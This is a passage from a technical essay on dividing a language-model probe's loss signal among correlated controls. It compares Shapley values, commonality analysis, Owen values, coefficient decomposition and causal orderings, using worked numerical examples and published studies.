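Every non-empty set of controls has its own part, the signal that exactly those controls share, so n controls have 2ⁿ − 1 parts. Three controls have 7 parts, and ten have 1,023. With three controls, the part shared by A and B but not C is v(A,C) + v(B,C) − v(C) − v(A,B,C). The formulas get longer as controls are added, and they are easy to get wrong. Nimon, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Erratum*, corrected a sign in the four-predictor formulas that accompanied their software for commonality analysis. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *rdacca.hp*, report that variation partitioning could handle at most four groups of predictors before their software removed the limit.

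Commonality analysis produces as many parts as there are values of v to measure, and the parts can be calculated from the values or the values from the parts. It therefore rearranges the measurements without summarising them, and it doesn't determine which controls should get credit for a shared part.

A real case with three predictors also shows that a control's largest and smallest shares need not come from adding it first or last. *Emotion and expertise* uses three features of music to predict listeners' judgments of how positive its emotion is: attack rate (how quickly the notes follow one another), mode (major or minor) and pitch height. The R-squared of 0.833 splits into seven parts, two of them negative. Four parts involve pitch height: 0.025 unique to it, 0.068 shared with mode, −0.018 shared with attack rate, and −0.025 shared with both.

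Pitch height's share at any position in the order is the sum of the parts that involve pitch height and none of the features already in the regression.

| Features already in | Share of pitch height |
|---|---|
| None | 0.051 |
| Attack rate | 0.094 |
| Mode | 0.008 |
| Attack rate and mode | 0.025 |

Pitch height's share can fall outside the range between its first-in and last-in values. It gets 0.051 when added first and 0.025 when added last, but when added second it gets either 0.094 or 0.008, depending on which control came before it. Reporting only the first-in and last-in shares would hide this twelvefold difference.

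### Reading a cumulative chart

Carmichael presents the controls for GPT-2 as a row of cumulative bars. Controlling for max-softmax confidence lowers the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289, adding activation norm changes nothing, and adding logit entropy lowers it to 0.211. In this order, the shares are 0.225 for confidence, 0.000 for norm and 0.078 for entropy. The drop from entropy is 15% of the raw correlation, though Carmichael describes it as a further 27%, measured against the 0.289 that was left.

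Carmichael also measured the effect of norm alone and confidence alone on three models, which is enough to calculate both orders for that pair.

| Model | Confidence first | Norm second | Norm first | Confidence second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.225 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.414 | −0.004 | 0.004 | 0.406 | 0.410 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.083 | −0.015 | −0.037 | 0.105 | 0.068 |

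Confidence absorbs far more than the norm in either order on all three models, so Carmichael's description of confidence as the main confound holds relative to the norm. The norm's contribution on Pythia 410M is negative in both orders, and confidence absorbs more when it is added second. The GPT-2 bars don't allow the same comparison between confidence and entropy, because they show entropy only when it is added last. If the two overlap there as they do in the running example, entropy would absorb more when added first, and confidence would then absorb less.

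A cumulative chart of this kind shows the shares for only one ordering, so its steps can't be used to rank correlated controls by importance. The first and last bars, which show the raw signal and the remainder, would be the same in any ordering. Carmichael reports that, for a larger set of four controls, the total explained and the unexplained residual are "stable" while the individual shares vary with the ordering. This stability follows from the telescoping sum for any model and any controls, so it isn't evidence that the remainder is robust.

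A researcher needs a reason from outside the regression to prefer one ordering, such as knowing which variable causes which. *Graph-based causal variance decompositions* (2026) treats each ordering as defining a different quantity to estimate. Without a reason to prefer one ordering, a researcher can average a control's share over all the orderings, which gives the control's Shapley value.

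## The Shapley value: averaging over all orderings

Averaging over the two orderings in the running example gives confidence (A) a Shapley value of 0.199 and entropy (B) one of 0.084.

| | Added first | Added second | Shapley value | Percentage of raw signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (confidence) | 0.281 | 0.116 | 0.199 | 39.7% |
| B (entropy) | 0.167 | 0.001 | 0.084 | 16.8% |
| Remainder | – | – | 0.217 | 43.5% |

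With two controls, the rule gives each one its unique part plus half of the shared part. Half of the shared 0.165 is 0.083, which raises confidence from 0.116 to 0.199 and entropy from 0.001 to 0.084. About 98% of entropy's share is therefore signal that confidence could also have absorbed. Once confidence is in the regression, adding entropy removes much less of the signal than its 16.8% share suggests.

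### The formula

For a control i among n controls, the Shapley value is

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

The sum runs over all n! orderings, and in each ordering P is the set of controls that come before i. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

Collecting the orderings that have the same controls before i gives an equivalent formula:

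φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of controls in S. Those controls can come before i in |S|! orders, and the rest can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. The weight is therefore the fraction of orderings in which exactly the controls in S precede i.

With three controls, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single control and 1/3 for the pair. In the study of emotion in music, the Shapley value of pitch height is the weighted sum of its four possible shares, 0.051/3 + 0.094/6 + 0.008/6 + 0.025/3, or 0.042. Dividing each part of the commonality analysis equally among the features that share it gives the same number, because pitch height receives all of its unique 0.025, half of 0.068, half of −0.018 and a third of −0.025.

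### What the axioms require of controls

Averaging over orderings may look like a mere compromise, but it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v of the full set. The shares and the remainder therefore add up to the raw signal.
- Symmetry: two controls get equal shares if they make the same marginal contribution to every set that contains neither.
- Null player: a control gets zero if adding it never changes v, whichever controls are already in.
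- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each control's share is the sum of its shares under the two.

The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists three axioms from Shapley's 1953 paper rather than four, since a single condition can cover both efficiency and null players.

Efficiency allows negative shares. On Pythia 410M, Carmichael's figures for one and two controls give a Shapley value of 0.094 for confidence and −0.026 for activation norm, for a total of 0.068. Confidence therefore accounts for 138% of what the two absorb together, which is correct but can't be shown in a pie chart.

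A control can be uncorrelated with the probe's score and still not count as a null player. If it correlates only with the loss, it gets zero under the covariance drop, but rescaling gives it a negative share under the correlation drop.

By additivity, if v is the average over two language models, each control's share is the average of its shares on the two models. This does not extend to percentages of the raw signal, because the raw signal may differ between the models.

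### Why only one rule satisfies them

The usual proof writes v as a weighted sum of simple value functions, one for each non-empty set T of controls. The function for T equals 1 when S contains all of T and 0 otherwise. Controls outside T never change its value, so they get zero. Controls inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes each share 1/|T|. Every value function can be written as such a sum with exactly one choice of weights, so additivity determines every share.

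The running example has three pieces: 0.2813 for confidence alone, 0.1667 for entropy alone, and −0.1653 for the pair. The pair's piece is negative because the two controls overlap. Each control gets half of it, so confidence gets 0.2813 − 0.0827 = 0.1986 and entropy gets 0.1667 − 0.0827 = 0.0840.

These pieces need not resemble anything a probe experiment could produce, so one might ask why a rule for probes should have to handle them. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proves that it is enough to apply the axioms to a much smaller set of value functions, namely those we get by ignoring some of the controls, and sums and differences of these.

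The Shapley value can also be derived without assuming additivity. Efficiency and symmetry determine the same rule if a control's share can depend only on its own marginal contributions. Hart describes another derivation, from his 1989 work with Mas-Colell, that assigns each set of controls a single number, called the potential. A control's share is the drop in potential when it is removed from the set, and the drops for each set must add up to that set's v. In the running example, the potential is 0.281 for confidence alone and 0.167 for entropy alone. For the pair, it must be (0.283 + 0.281 + 0.167)/2, or 0.365. Removing entropy lowers it by 0.084, which is entropy's Shapley value.

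None of these proofs says anything about which v to use. The three value functions from the running example give quite different divisions:

| Value function | A (confidence) | B (entropy) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in correlation | 39.7% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| Drop in covariance | 47.1% | 25.1% | 27.8% |
| Drop in information | 53.5% | 29.6% | 16.8% |

All three rows satisfy the axioms, so the uniqueness result can't justify a percentage unless the researcher has defended the choice of v. The result only rules out other ways of dividing a given v.

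### From game theory to regression

Statisticians arrived at the same rule without game theory. *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (Grömping, 2007) traces it to a 1980 textbook by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. They proposed averaging each regressor's sequential contribution to the explained variance over all orderings, and many statisticians still call the method LMG after them. Their justification was rather ad hoc. Kruskal made the idea better known in 1987, although he mainly recommended a variant whose shares do not add up to the total.

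Others then reinvented or extended the method. Theil and Chung applied the averaging to information in 1988, a precedent for using the information drop as v. Chevan and Sutherland extended it to other regression models in 1991 under the name hierarchical partitioning, and a year later Stufken pointed out that their method was the Shapley value. Lipovetsky and Conklin derived LMG again in 2001, starting from game theory. Grömping aimed to bring this literature together and work out what the method estimates.

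Budescu's dominance analysis of 1993 gives each regressor its LMG share but also compares regressors in pairs. One regressor has general dominance over another if its average share is larger, and complete dominance if it contributes more than the other to every set that contains neither. Complete dominance is the stronger finding for a probe, since no choice of weights on the sets could reverse it. With two controls, the only such set is the empty one, so confidence completely dominates entropy in the running example, 0.281 to 0.167. With four controls, each pair requires four comparisons, and one control can easily have the higher average without contributing more in all four.

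Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, is sceptical of the most detailed form of dominance analysis. She thinks it would be better to model how the variables affect one another than to get more detail from a crude method.

### How this differs from SHAP

In machine learning, Shapley values are best known through SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP explains one prediction at a time. Its players are the model's input features, and their shares add up to the difference between that prediction and a baseline, usually the average prediction. Here the players are controls, most of which are not inputs to the probe, and the payoff is a correlation over a whole dataset. A share of 0.084 for entropy therefore gives no information about any single token or about how the probe computes its score.

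Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, use the explanatory kind. Their players include the tokens in a sentence, and their payoff is a language model's output, which they recompute after replacing tokens with padding. They looked for tokens that the model combines non-additively and found, for example, that pairs within an idiom often interact more strongly than other pairs.

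Leaving out a player works differently for tokens and for controls. A language model always needs some input, so a token that is left out has to be replaced, and the result can depend on the replacement. Leaving out a control only requires fitting the regression without it.

### Computing the shares

The subset formula needs v for all 2ⁿ sets, counting the empty one. Averaging over orderings directly would mean going through n! of them.

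| Controls | Sets | Orderings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 24 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

For a fixed probe, this takes little compute. The researcher ranks the variables once and computes one matrix of correlations among the score, the loss and the controls. Every partial correlation can be calculated from that matrix without going back to the tokens, so ten controls are manageable. Software can impose a tighter limit. Grömping warns in a 2015 review that one R package for hierarchical partitioning is reliable only up to nine regressors. If v requires training new probes for every set, even ten controls may be too many.

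The alternative is to sample. The researcher draws random orderings, adds the controls in each order, records the marginal contributions and averages them. Within each ordering the contributions add up to the full total, so the averages do too, however few orderings the researcher draws. Only the division between controls is uncertain. In the running example, entropy's contributions of 0.167 and 0.001 have a standard deviation of 0.083, so 1,000 random orderings would give its share a standard error of 0.083/√1000, or 0.003. (Nobody would sample with two controls, of course, since both orderings are easy to compute.)

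### The spread across orderings is not a confidence interval

Entropy's share runs from 0.001 to 0.167 depending on the order of the controls. This range comes from the correlation between the controls, not from sampling error, and it would be just as wide if the researcher had infinitely many tokens and knew every correlation exactly. Carmichael reports ranges of this kind over the 24 orderings of four controls, and they don't measure sampling error either.

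Sampling error comes from having measured only some of the text the researcher cares about. One can estimate it with a bootstrap, which recomputes the result on many resampled versions of the data:

1. Draw documents at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data. Keep all the tokens of each drawn document together.
2. Rank the variables again and recompute v for every set of controls.
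3. Compute the Shapley values, the remainder and any percentages.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of each result.

Resampling single tokens would usually make the intervals too narrow. Tokens from one document share a topic and a style, so 50,000 tokens from 100 documents carry less information than 50,000 from unrelated texts. Bootstrapping the difference between the shares of confidence and entropy tests whether confidence has the larger share. Overlap between their separate intervals does not show whether the shares differ, because both come from the same data and tend to be correlated.

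These intervals can still miss the true value more often than they should. Grömping mentions simulations in which bootstrap intervals for LMG shares missed it up to about twice as often as intended, so a nominal 95% interval might cover it only 90% of the time. Those simulations used R-squared, and the correlation drop behaves differently under rescaling, so its intervals could be better or worse.

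A narrow interval also does not show that the data can distinguish two controls. In Grömping's main simulations, with four regressors and 500 repetitions per setting, LMG shares usually varied most when the correlations were weak. Strong correlation pulls the shares toward one another, which can make them stable even when the data provide little evidence about either regressor.

Training the probe also adds variation. For GPT-2, Carmichael trained 20 probes from different random starting points at one layer and reports a 95% interval of 0.2817 to 0.2827 for the partial correlation. He notes that the interval reflects only variation from the starting points, because the activations and dataset were held fixed. A bootstrap with a fixed probe captures variation from the choice of documents but not from training. To capture both, a researcher also has to retrain the probe on resampled training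 documents.

### Counting the same control twice

Because symmetry treats every control as one player, the result depends on what the researcher counts as a control. Suppose someone adds the logarithm of max-softmax confidence to the running example. Taking logarithms preserves the order of the tokens, so after ranking, the new control is an exact copy of confidence, and v of the full set stays at 0.283.

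Entropy's share falls anyway. Entropy comes first in half of the orderings when there is one version of confidence, but in only a third when there are two. In the other orderings it absorbs just 0.001, so its Shapley value becomes (0.167 + 0.001 + 0.001)/3, or 0.056. The two versions of confidence get 0.113 each, or 0.226 together.

| Controls and rule | Confidence, all copies | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
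| One copy, Shapley value | 0.199 | 0.084 |
| Two copies, Shapley value | 0.226 | 0.056 |
| Nine copies, Shapley value | 0.265 | 0.018 |
| Two copies, grouped (Owen value) | 0.199 | 0.084 |

Few researchers would include an exact copy of a confound, but near copies are common. A researcher might reasonably control for max-softmax confidence, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and the log-probability of the top token. They might then conclude that confidence matters far more than token frequency, partly because they measured confidence three times.

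The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, avoids this. The researcher first sorts the controls into groups, then averages only over orderings that keep each group together. With the two copies in one group, four of the six orderings remain. Entropy comes first in two of them and last in the other two, so it gets (0.167 + 0.001)/2, which is 0.084 again. The copies split 0.199 between them.

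The Owen value gives a group the same total as it would get if the researcher entered the whole group as a single control. Doing that is simpler if only the totals matter. The Owen value is useful when the division inside a group matters too.

Shapley values can depend on how players are grouped, and duplicates are the extreme case. *Understanding Shapley Values with Venn Diagrams* gives an example where three people share a $17 software bill. Alice pays $5.50, Bob $6.50 and Charlie $5. If Alice and Bob count as one player, they pay $9.50 together and Charlie pays $7.50, although no price has changed and nobody's needs are redundant.

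Grouping therefore shifts the problem to choosing the groups. Confidence and entropy both summarise the model's output distribution, so a researcher could group them together and put token frequency in another group, or keep all three separate. The data can't determine which grouping is right. The researcher should choose the groups before computing any shares, and reporting the result under at least one other reasonable grouping would help.

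### Objections and replies

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) criticises the use of Shapley values to explain models, partly for how such methods handle missing features. If a method fills them in without regard to the present features, it can test the model on inputs that would never occur. If it fills them in with values that fit the present features, a feature the model ignores can get credit because it correlates with one the model uses.

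Using controls avoids the unrealistic inputs, but a confound can still get credit just because it correlates with another. When confidence and entropy correlate at 0.833, entropy has zero weight in the regression and adds nothing after confidence. Its Shapley value is still 0.083, about 30% of the total, because it absorbs 0.167 when added first. The null-player axiom does not prevent this, because it assigns zero only to a confound that adds nothing in any ordering.

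Whether that is a fault depends on what the share is for. Feldman, who designed a rival rule in 2005, argued that a regressor with a zero coefficient should get a zero share. Grömping replies that this is reasonable for prediction but not always for causal explanation. If X₁ affects the outcome only through X₂ and X₃, its coefficient is zero once they are in the regression, although changing X₁ would change the outcome. If X₂ causes X₁ instead, a share of zero makes sense, but the regression can look exactly the same. She therefore regards LMG's tendency to equalise shares as a sensible precaution.

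This defence is weaker for confidence and entropy. Both are calculated from the same output distribution, so the model does not produce one through the other. Splitting their overlap equally is therefore a convention for describing it, not a way to allow for two possible causal orders. When a causal order is known, asymmetric Shapley values can use it by dropping the symmetry requirement.

Kumar and colleagues also question whether additivity has any clear meaning for explanations. For controls, it has the modest meaning given above, that shares should average properly across models or datasets, and the other proofs of uniqueness don't require it. I would not put much weight on this objection here, since the choice of v affects the shares far more.

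A more serious problem is how much the average leaves out. Four controls have 15 values of v, and the Shapley values reduce them to four numbers. In the running example, 0.199 and 0.084 could also come from two controls that do not overlap at all. Singhvi and colleagues measure what an additive account misses by taking the value with both players, subtracting the value of each alone, and adding the value with neither. For confidence and entropy that gives 0.283 − 0.281 − 0.167 + 0, or −0.165, which is the shared part with its sign reversed. Reporting it next to the Shapley values would show that the controls overlap heavily. With more controls, each one's first-in and last-in shares are easy to add, though they can miss the extremes, as the pitch-height case shows.

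Shares also don't reliably predict what would happen if someone changed the model. Grömping points out that intervening on one regressor can change its correlations with the others, and the shares depend on those correlations. For instance, rescaling a language model's outputs to make it less confident would change both confidence and entropy, and the probe's signal might not fall by an amount close to either share.

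Grömping's 2015 review concedes that no measure of variable importance yet has a convincing theoretical basis, and recommends some measures only for crude assessment where no good theory of the subject exists. Most work on probes for loss lacks such a theory. An entropy share of 16.8% is therefore usable as a crude assessment, provided the researcher also reports the value function, the list of controls and how much the controls overlap.

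## Other ways to treat the signal that controls share

Confidence and entropy could each account for the same 0.165 of the running example's signal, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. That is reasonable when a researcher has no reason to treat the controls differently. Other methods divide the overlap according to the controls' regression coefficients, their unique parts or a causal order, or leave it undivided. They give very different results on the same correlations.

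| Method | Suits a researcher who wants to know | Confidence (A) | Entropy (B) | Undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | what each control absorbs on average, if no order is better than another | 0.199 | 0.084 | – |
| Coefficient decomposition | which controls change the score's coefficient in the full regression | 0.261 | 0.022 | – |
| Product measure | how much each control adds to the fitted part of the loss | 0.333 | 0.028 | – |
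| Proportional marginal decomposition | how to divide the total if a redundant control should get nothing | 0.279 | 0.003 | – |
| Asymmetric Shapley value, A first | what B adds if A causes B | 0.281 | 0.001 | – |
| Asymmetric Shapley value, B first | what A adds if B causes A | 0.116 | 0.167 | – |
| Unique and shared parts | what only one of the controls can absorb | 0.116 | 0.001 | 0.165 |

The product measure divides the covariance drop, so its shares add up to 0.361. The other rows add up to 0.283, apart from rounding.

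### Coefficient decomposition

Gelbach compares two regressions instead of adding controls one at a time. The first predicts the loss from the probe's score alone, and the second from the score and all the controls. The score's coefficient changes from the first regression to the second, and he divides that change among the controls.

The division follows from the formula for omitted-variable bias. With every variable standardised, the full regression is

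y = βs + γ₁A + γ₂B + e

where e is uncorrelated with s, A and B. Regressing each control on the score gives A = δ₁s + u₁ and B = δ₂s + u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are uncorrelated with s. Substituting these into the full regression gives

y = (β + γ₁δ₁ + γ₂δ₂)s + (γ₁u₁ + γ₂u₂ + e)

Nothing in the second bracket correlates with s, so the first bracket must be the coefficient from regressing y on s alone. Adding the controls therefore lowers the coefficient by γ₁δ₁ + γ₂δ₂, which has one term per control.

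In the running example, the score's coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.217. The slopes of the controls on the score, δ₁ and δ₂, are 0.6 and 0.5. In the full regression, the coefficients are 0.435 for confidence and 0.043 for entropy. Confidence therefore accounts for 0.6 × 0.435 = 0.261 of the drop, and entropy accounts for 0.5 × 0.043 = 0.022.

This method does not depend on the order of the controls, because the full regression contains them all at once. It also takes less computation than the Shapley value, since ten controls require only the full regression and ten simple regressions, rather than an evaluation of 1,024 sets of controls.

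The total equals the drop in correlation here only because the score and the loss have the same correlations with the controls. In general, the partial correlation is the coefficient β multiplied by √[(1 − R²(s)) / (1 − R²(y))], where R²(s) and R²(y) are the shares of variance in the score and the loss that the controls explain. If these shares differ, the coefficient and the correlation fall by different amounts.

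The researcher also has to choose which variable is the outcome. In the earlier case, a control C correlates at 0.6 with the loss and at 0 with the score, while score and loss correlate at 0.4. When the loss is the outcome, the score's coefficient stays at 0.4 and C's share of the signal is zero. When the score is the outcome, the loss's coefficient rises from 0.4 to 0.625 and C's share is −0.225. The partial correlation between score and loss is 0.5 either way. Using the loss as the outcome makes sense for a probe meant to predict loss, but the choice needs to be stated.

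### Why it disagrees with the Shapley value

The Shapley value gives entropy almost four times as much as the coefficient decomposition does, because it also uses a regression that leaves out confidence. In that regression, entropy's coefficient is 0.333 instead of 0.043, because entropy acts as a proxy for confidence. Multiplying 0.333 by entropy's slope of 0.5 gives 0.167, the share entropy gets when it is added first.

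The main question is whether entropy should get credit for acting as a proxy for confidence. If the full regression describes how the loss depends on these variables, 0.333 is a biased coefficient and entropy should not get that credit. If confidence and entropy are two imperfect summaries of the same thing, confidence's larger coefficient may only mean that it is the better summary, which is a weak reason to give it nearly all of the overlap. The second description seems closer to the truth for these two controls.

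The disagreement grows with the correlation between the controls. The next table shows entropy's percentage of the total, with the other correlations held fixed.

| Correlation of A and B | Shapley value | Coefficient decomposition | Proportional marginal decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% | 32% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 31% | 21% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 8% | 1% |
| 0.833 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 30% | −29% | 8% |

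At a correlation of 0.5, the choice of rule hardly matters. At 0.9, the coefficient decomposition assigns −29% to entropy and 129% to confidence, while the Shapley value hardly changes. Entropy's share is negative because of suppression, even though entropy absorbs some signal whether it is added first or last.

The coefficient decomposition handles duplicates better than Shapley values do. If a researcher adds an exact copy of confidence, the data cannot determine the two copies' separate coefficients, but their sum stays at 0.435 and entropy keeps its 0.022. Adding the same copy lowered entropy's Shapley value from 0.084 to 0.056. With near copies, the separate coefficients are unstable, so it is safer to add their terms and report one share for the group.

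### The product measure

The product measure, which John Pratt defended in 1987, divides R-squared. It multiplies each control's standardised coefficient by that control's correlation with the outcome:

share(k) = b(k) × r(y,k)

The coefficients b(k) come from regressing the loss on the controls without the probe's score. To divide the covariance drop instead, the researcher replaces r(y,k) with r(s,k), the control's correlation with the score. The two correlations are equal in the running example, so both versions give 0.556 × 0.6 = 0.333 for confidence and 0.056 × 0.5 = 0.028 for entropy. As percentages, these shares match those of the coefficient decomposition, but this match also depends on the correlations being equal.

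The part of the loss that the controls fit is 0.556A + 0.056B. Its variance, 0.361, is the sum of 0.556² = 0.309 for confidence, 0.056² = 0.003 for entropy, and 0.049 from the covariance between the two terms. The product measure splits that 0.049 equally between the two controls. The Shapley value also makes an equal split, but of the much larger shared part, 0.165.

Its main weakness is that a control that helps can get a zero or negative share. In the case from Wilming and colleagues, the control that measures only noise gets zero because it is uncorrelated with the target, although adding it doubles R-squared. A share is negative whenever a control's coefficient and its correlation with the target have opposite signs, as entropy's do above a correlation of 0.833.

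### Proportional marginal decomposition

Feldman's rule, proportional marginal decomposition, averages over orderings as the Shapley value does but gives them unequal weights. The weight of an ordering is proportional to

1 / [(v(N) − v(S₁)) × (v(N) − v(S₂)) × … × (v(N) − v(Sₙ₋₁))]

where N is the full set of n controls and Sₖ contains the first k in the ordering. An ordering gets a large weight if its early controls leave little for the later ones to absorb.

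With two controls, the rule divides the total in proportion to each control's unique part. The unique part is 0.116 for confidence and 0.001 for entropy, so confidence gets 0.279 and entropy gets 0.003. A control that adds nothing once the others are included gets nothing, as Feldman wanted.

The drawback is that tiny unique parts determine the whole division. Lowering the correlation between the controls from 0.8 to 0.7 raises entropy's share from 1% to 11% but changes its Shapley value by one percentage point. An estimated unique part of 0.001 could easily be sampling error, and a different set of documents might then give entropy several times the share.

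Feldman designed the rule for R-squared, where unique parts cannot be negative, but they can be negative under the correlation drop. On Pythia 410M, activation norm has a unique part of −0.015 and confidence has one of 0.105, so the formula gives the ordering that starts with the norm a weight of −0.17. A negative weight has no meaning in an average over orderings, so the rule should not be used with the correlation drop.

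### Using a causal order

A researcher who knows that one control causes another can use that knowledge to choose how to weight the orderings. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) allows this by dropping the symmetry axiom. The distal version gives equal weight to all orderings that put known causes before their effects, and no weight to the rest. The proximate version puts effects before causes instead. Without any causal knowledge, both versions become the ordinary Shapley value.

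One argument against symmetry concerns redundant features. If one feature completely determines another, the two carry the same information about the model's output, and symmetry forces them to share the credit. Someone who knows which feature is the cause might prefer to give that feature all the credit.

They tested the idea on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Of the 12 features, age, sex, native country and race had to come before the other eight, such as education and marital status. This leaves one in 495 of the possible orderings. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the model's accuracy. Sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, so it gets credit for information that those features also carry.

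The result depends on an assumed causal order, which the calculation cannot test. Without symmetry, the remaining axioms also no longer determine a single division. Any set of weights on the orderings satisfies efficiency, additivity and the null-player condition, so the choice of weights needs a causal justification.

Confidence and entropy have no natural order, because the model doesn't produce either through the other. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for calculating Shapley values, puts features with no order among them into one group and imposes an order only between groups. With confidence and entropy in one group, both orderings remain, and the shares are again 0.199 and 0.084.

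An order is easier to justify for some other controls. The model computes an activation at a middle layer before it computes its output, so the norm of that activation could come before confidence. On Pythia 410M this order gives the norm −0.037 and confidence 0.105, compared with Shapley values of −0.026 and 0.094. But the norm could come first without being a cause of confidence, since other features of the same activations could determine both.

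Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced in 2020, put the causal knowledge into the value function instead. The value function uses what the model predicts when someone sets a feature to a certain value, rather than what it predicts when the feature is observed to have that value. It can be used with all the orderings or only with those that fit the causal order. Users of *shapr* must also specify whether the features in a group correlate because of a common cause or because they affect one another.

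For a probe's controls, this would require knowing how the association between score and loss changes under an intervention on confidence. A regression on observed tokens does not show this. The intervention is also hard to define, because confidence and entropy constrain each other. If a model with 50,000 possible tokens gives one of them a probability of 0.99, its entropy cannot exceed 0.16. Setting the confidence therefore requires deciding how to change the rest of the distribution, and different decisions could produce different shares.

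### Leaving the shared part undivided

Reporting the unique and shared parts is enough when the researcher only wants to know whether a control absorbs anything that the others cannot.

Shen and colleagues take this approach with their Encoding Probe, the regression described earlier that predicts activations from interpretable features. They remove groups of features both one at a time and in pairs. Removing one group increases the unexplained variance by the part that only that group explains. Removing two groups together increases it by both of their unique parts plus the part that only those two share. Subtracting the two separate increases from the joint increase therefore gives the shared part.

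They used about 230,000 short audio frames for the speech models and about 180,000 tokens for the text model BERT, including the 20% they held out for testing. At every layer of BERT and two versions of wav2vec2, removing lexical features raised the unexplained variance more than removing syntactic features did. Removing syntactic features still raised it when the lexical features stayed in, so they conclude that the models encode syntax beyond what word identity can explain.

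That conclusion depends on how well the lexical features capture word identity. They come from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, here of 100 numbers. A linear classifier could recover a word's part of speech from these vectors only 62.8% of the time, so some of the "unique" contribution of syntax may be lexical information missing from the vectors. Likewise, if the measure of confidence were noisy, some of the signal from confidence would be credited to entropy, and entropy's unique part would look too large.

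The size of a feature group also affects its contribution. When Shen and colleagues compressed the lexical vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the lexical contribution fell to about 57% of its original size, and with 10 numbers it fell to 29%. To check whether the number of columns alone was responsible, they shuffled features instead of removing them. The results barely changed, so the columns matter because of the information they contain. They still advise caution in ranking feature groups, and put more trust in comparing one group across models.

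One such comparison found that features can have a small unique part even when a probe can recover them. In the top layers of a wav2vec2 model trained to identify speakers, removing speaker identity left almost all of the variance unexplained, while removing the phonetic features made hardly any difference. An ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from those layers.

### Overlap with the model's own output

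In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) ran a regression that comes closer to the problem with confidence and entropy, because one of its predictors is the model's output. They trained a small six-layer transformer on sequences from three Markov chains, random processes in which the next token depends only on the current one, and treated each chain as a task. They then predicted the hidden states from the task, the current token and the model's output logits, the raw scores that become next-token probabilities.

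The three predictors together explained 92% to 97% of the variance at every layer. Yan and colleagues also report a partial R-squared for each predictor, which is the share it explains of the variance that the other two leave unexplained.

| Layer | Task | Current token | Output logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.04–0.05 |
| 2 | about 0.70 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.36 |
| 5 | about 0.42 | about 0.73 | 0.86 |

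The figures in the bottom row have different denominators and add up to about 2, so they are not shares of a common total. With a joint R-squared between 0.92 and 0.97, the values for layer 5 imply unique parts of roughly 18% to 49% of the total variance for the logits, 8% to 22% for the token and 2% to 6% for the task. Between 15% and 68% of the variance is then shared. The range is wide because the unique part is very sensitive to the exact joint R-squared when a partial R-squared is close to 1.

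As expected, the task and the token are nearly independent, with an R-squared of 0.028, but the logits overlap with both, at 0.36 for the task and 0.35 for the token. The model computes the logits from its last hidden state, which partly explains a high value for the logits at layer 5.

Yan and colleagues found that in the early layers, the hidden state was close to a task effect plus a token effect. By layer 5, the interaction between task and token made up 51% of the variance that task and token explained. Adding the logits to the regression absorbed nearly all of this interaction, and they conclude that it reflected the model's computation of the next token rather than a genuine interaction.

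The regression usefully shows that the logits account for the interaction, but it doesn't show that the interaction was only apparent. In a Markov chain, the right prediction depends jointly on the task and the current token, because the same token can have different likely successors in different chains. Logits that predict well must therefore contain the interaction. Similarly, if output confidence accounts for most of a probe's signal, the confidence may itself depend on the property the researcher was probing for.

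### A joint regression on known causes

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, trained a transformer on artificial sentences of 32 tokens. A tree of 31 hidden variables generates each sentence, with every variable producing two at the level below. Unusually, they knew every variable that generated their data, so they could predict the activations from all 63 variables (the hidden variables and the tokens) at once.

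They contrast this regression with a linear probe. If an activation encodes only one token, a probe for that token's parent in the tree will still partly succeed, because the token and its parent are correlated. The joint regression gives the parent a coefficient of exactly zero, because the parent predicts nothing more about the activation once the token is included. In the trained network, probes recovered 11% to 23% of a parent's variance wherever the network encoded its children. In layer 3, a probe could read one hidden variable perfectly, although that variable accounted for no more than about 10% of the activation's variance.

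Cagnetta and Acevedo report the variance of each variable's fitted contribution and the variance of all the contributions combined. At position 3 of layer 2, the separate variances add up to 85.5% of the activation's variance, while the combined contribution explains 86.7%. At position 16, they add up to 89.3%, while the combined contribution explains 87.8%. The differences come from covariance between the contributions, which is positive at position 3 and negative at position 16. The product measure would split these differences among the variables, but they are so small here that splitting them would hardly change each variable's share.

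For confidence and entropy, the same calculation gives 0.309 and 0.003, with 0.049 left over as covariance. The two controls' shared part is larger, at 0.165 on the correlation scale and 0.249 on the covariance scale. The leftover is small despite this overlap because the separate variances use coefficients from the full regression, which has already assigned most of the overlap to confidence.

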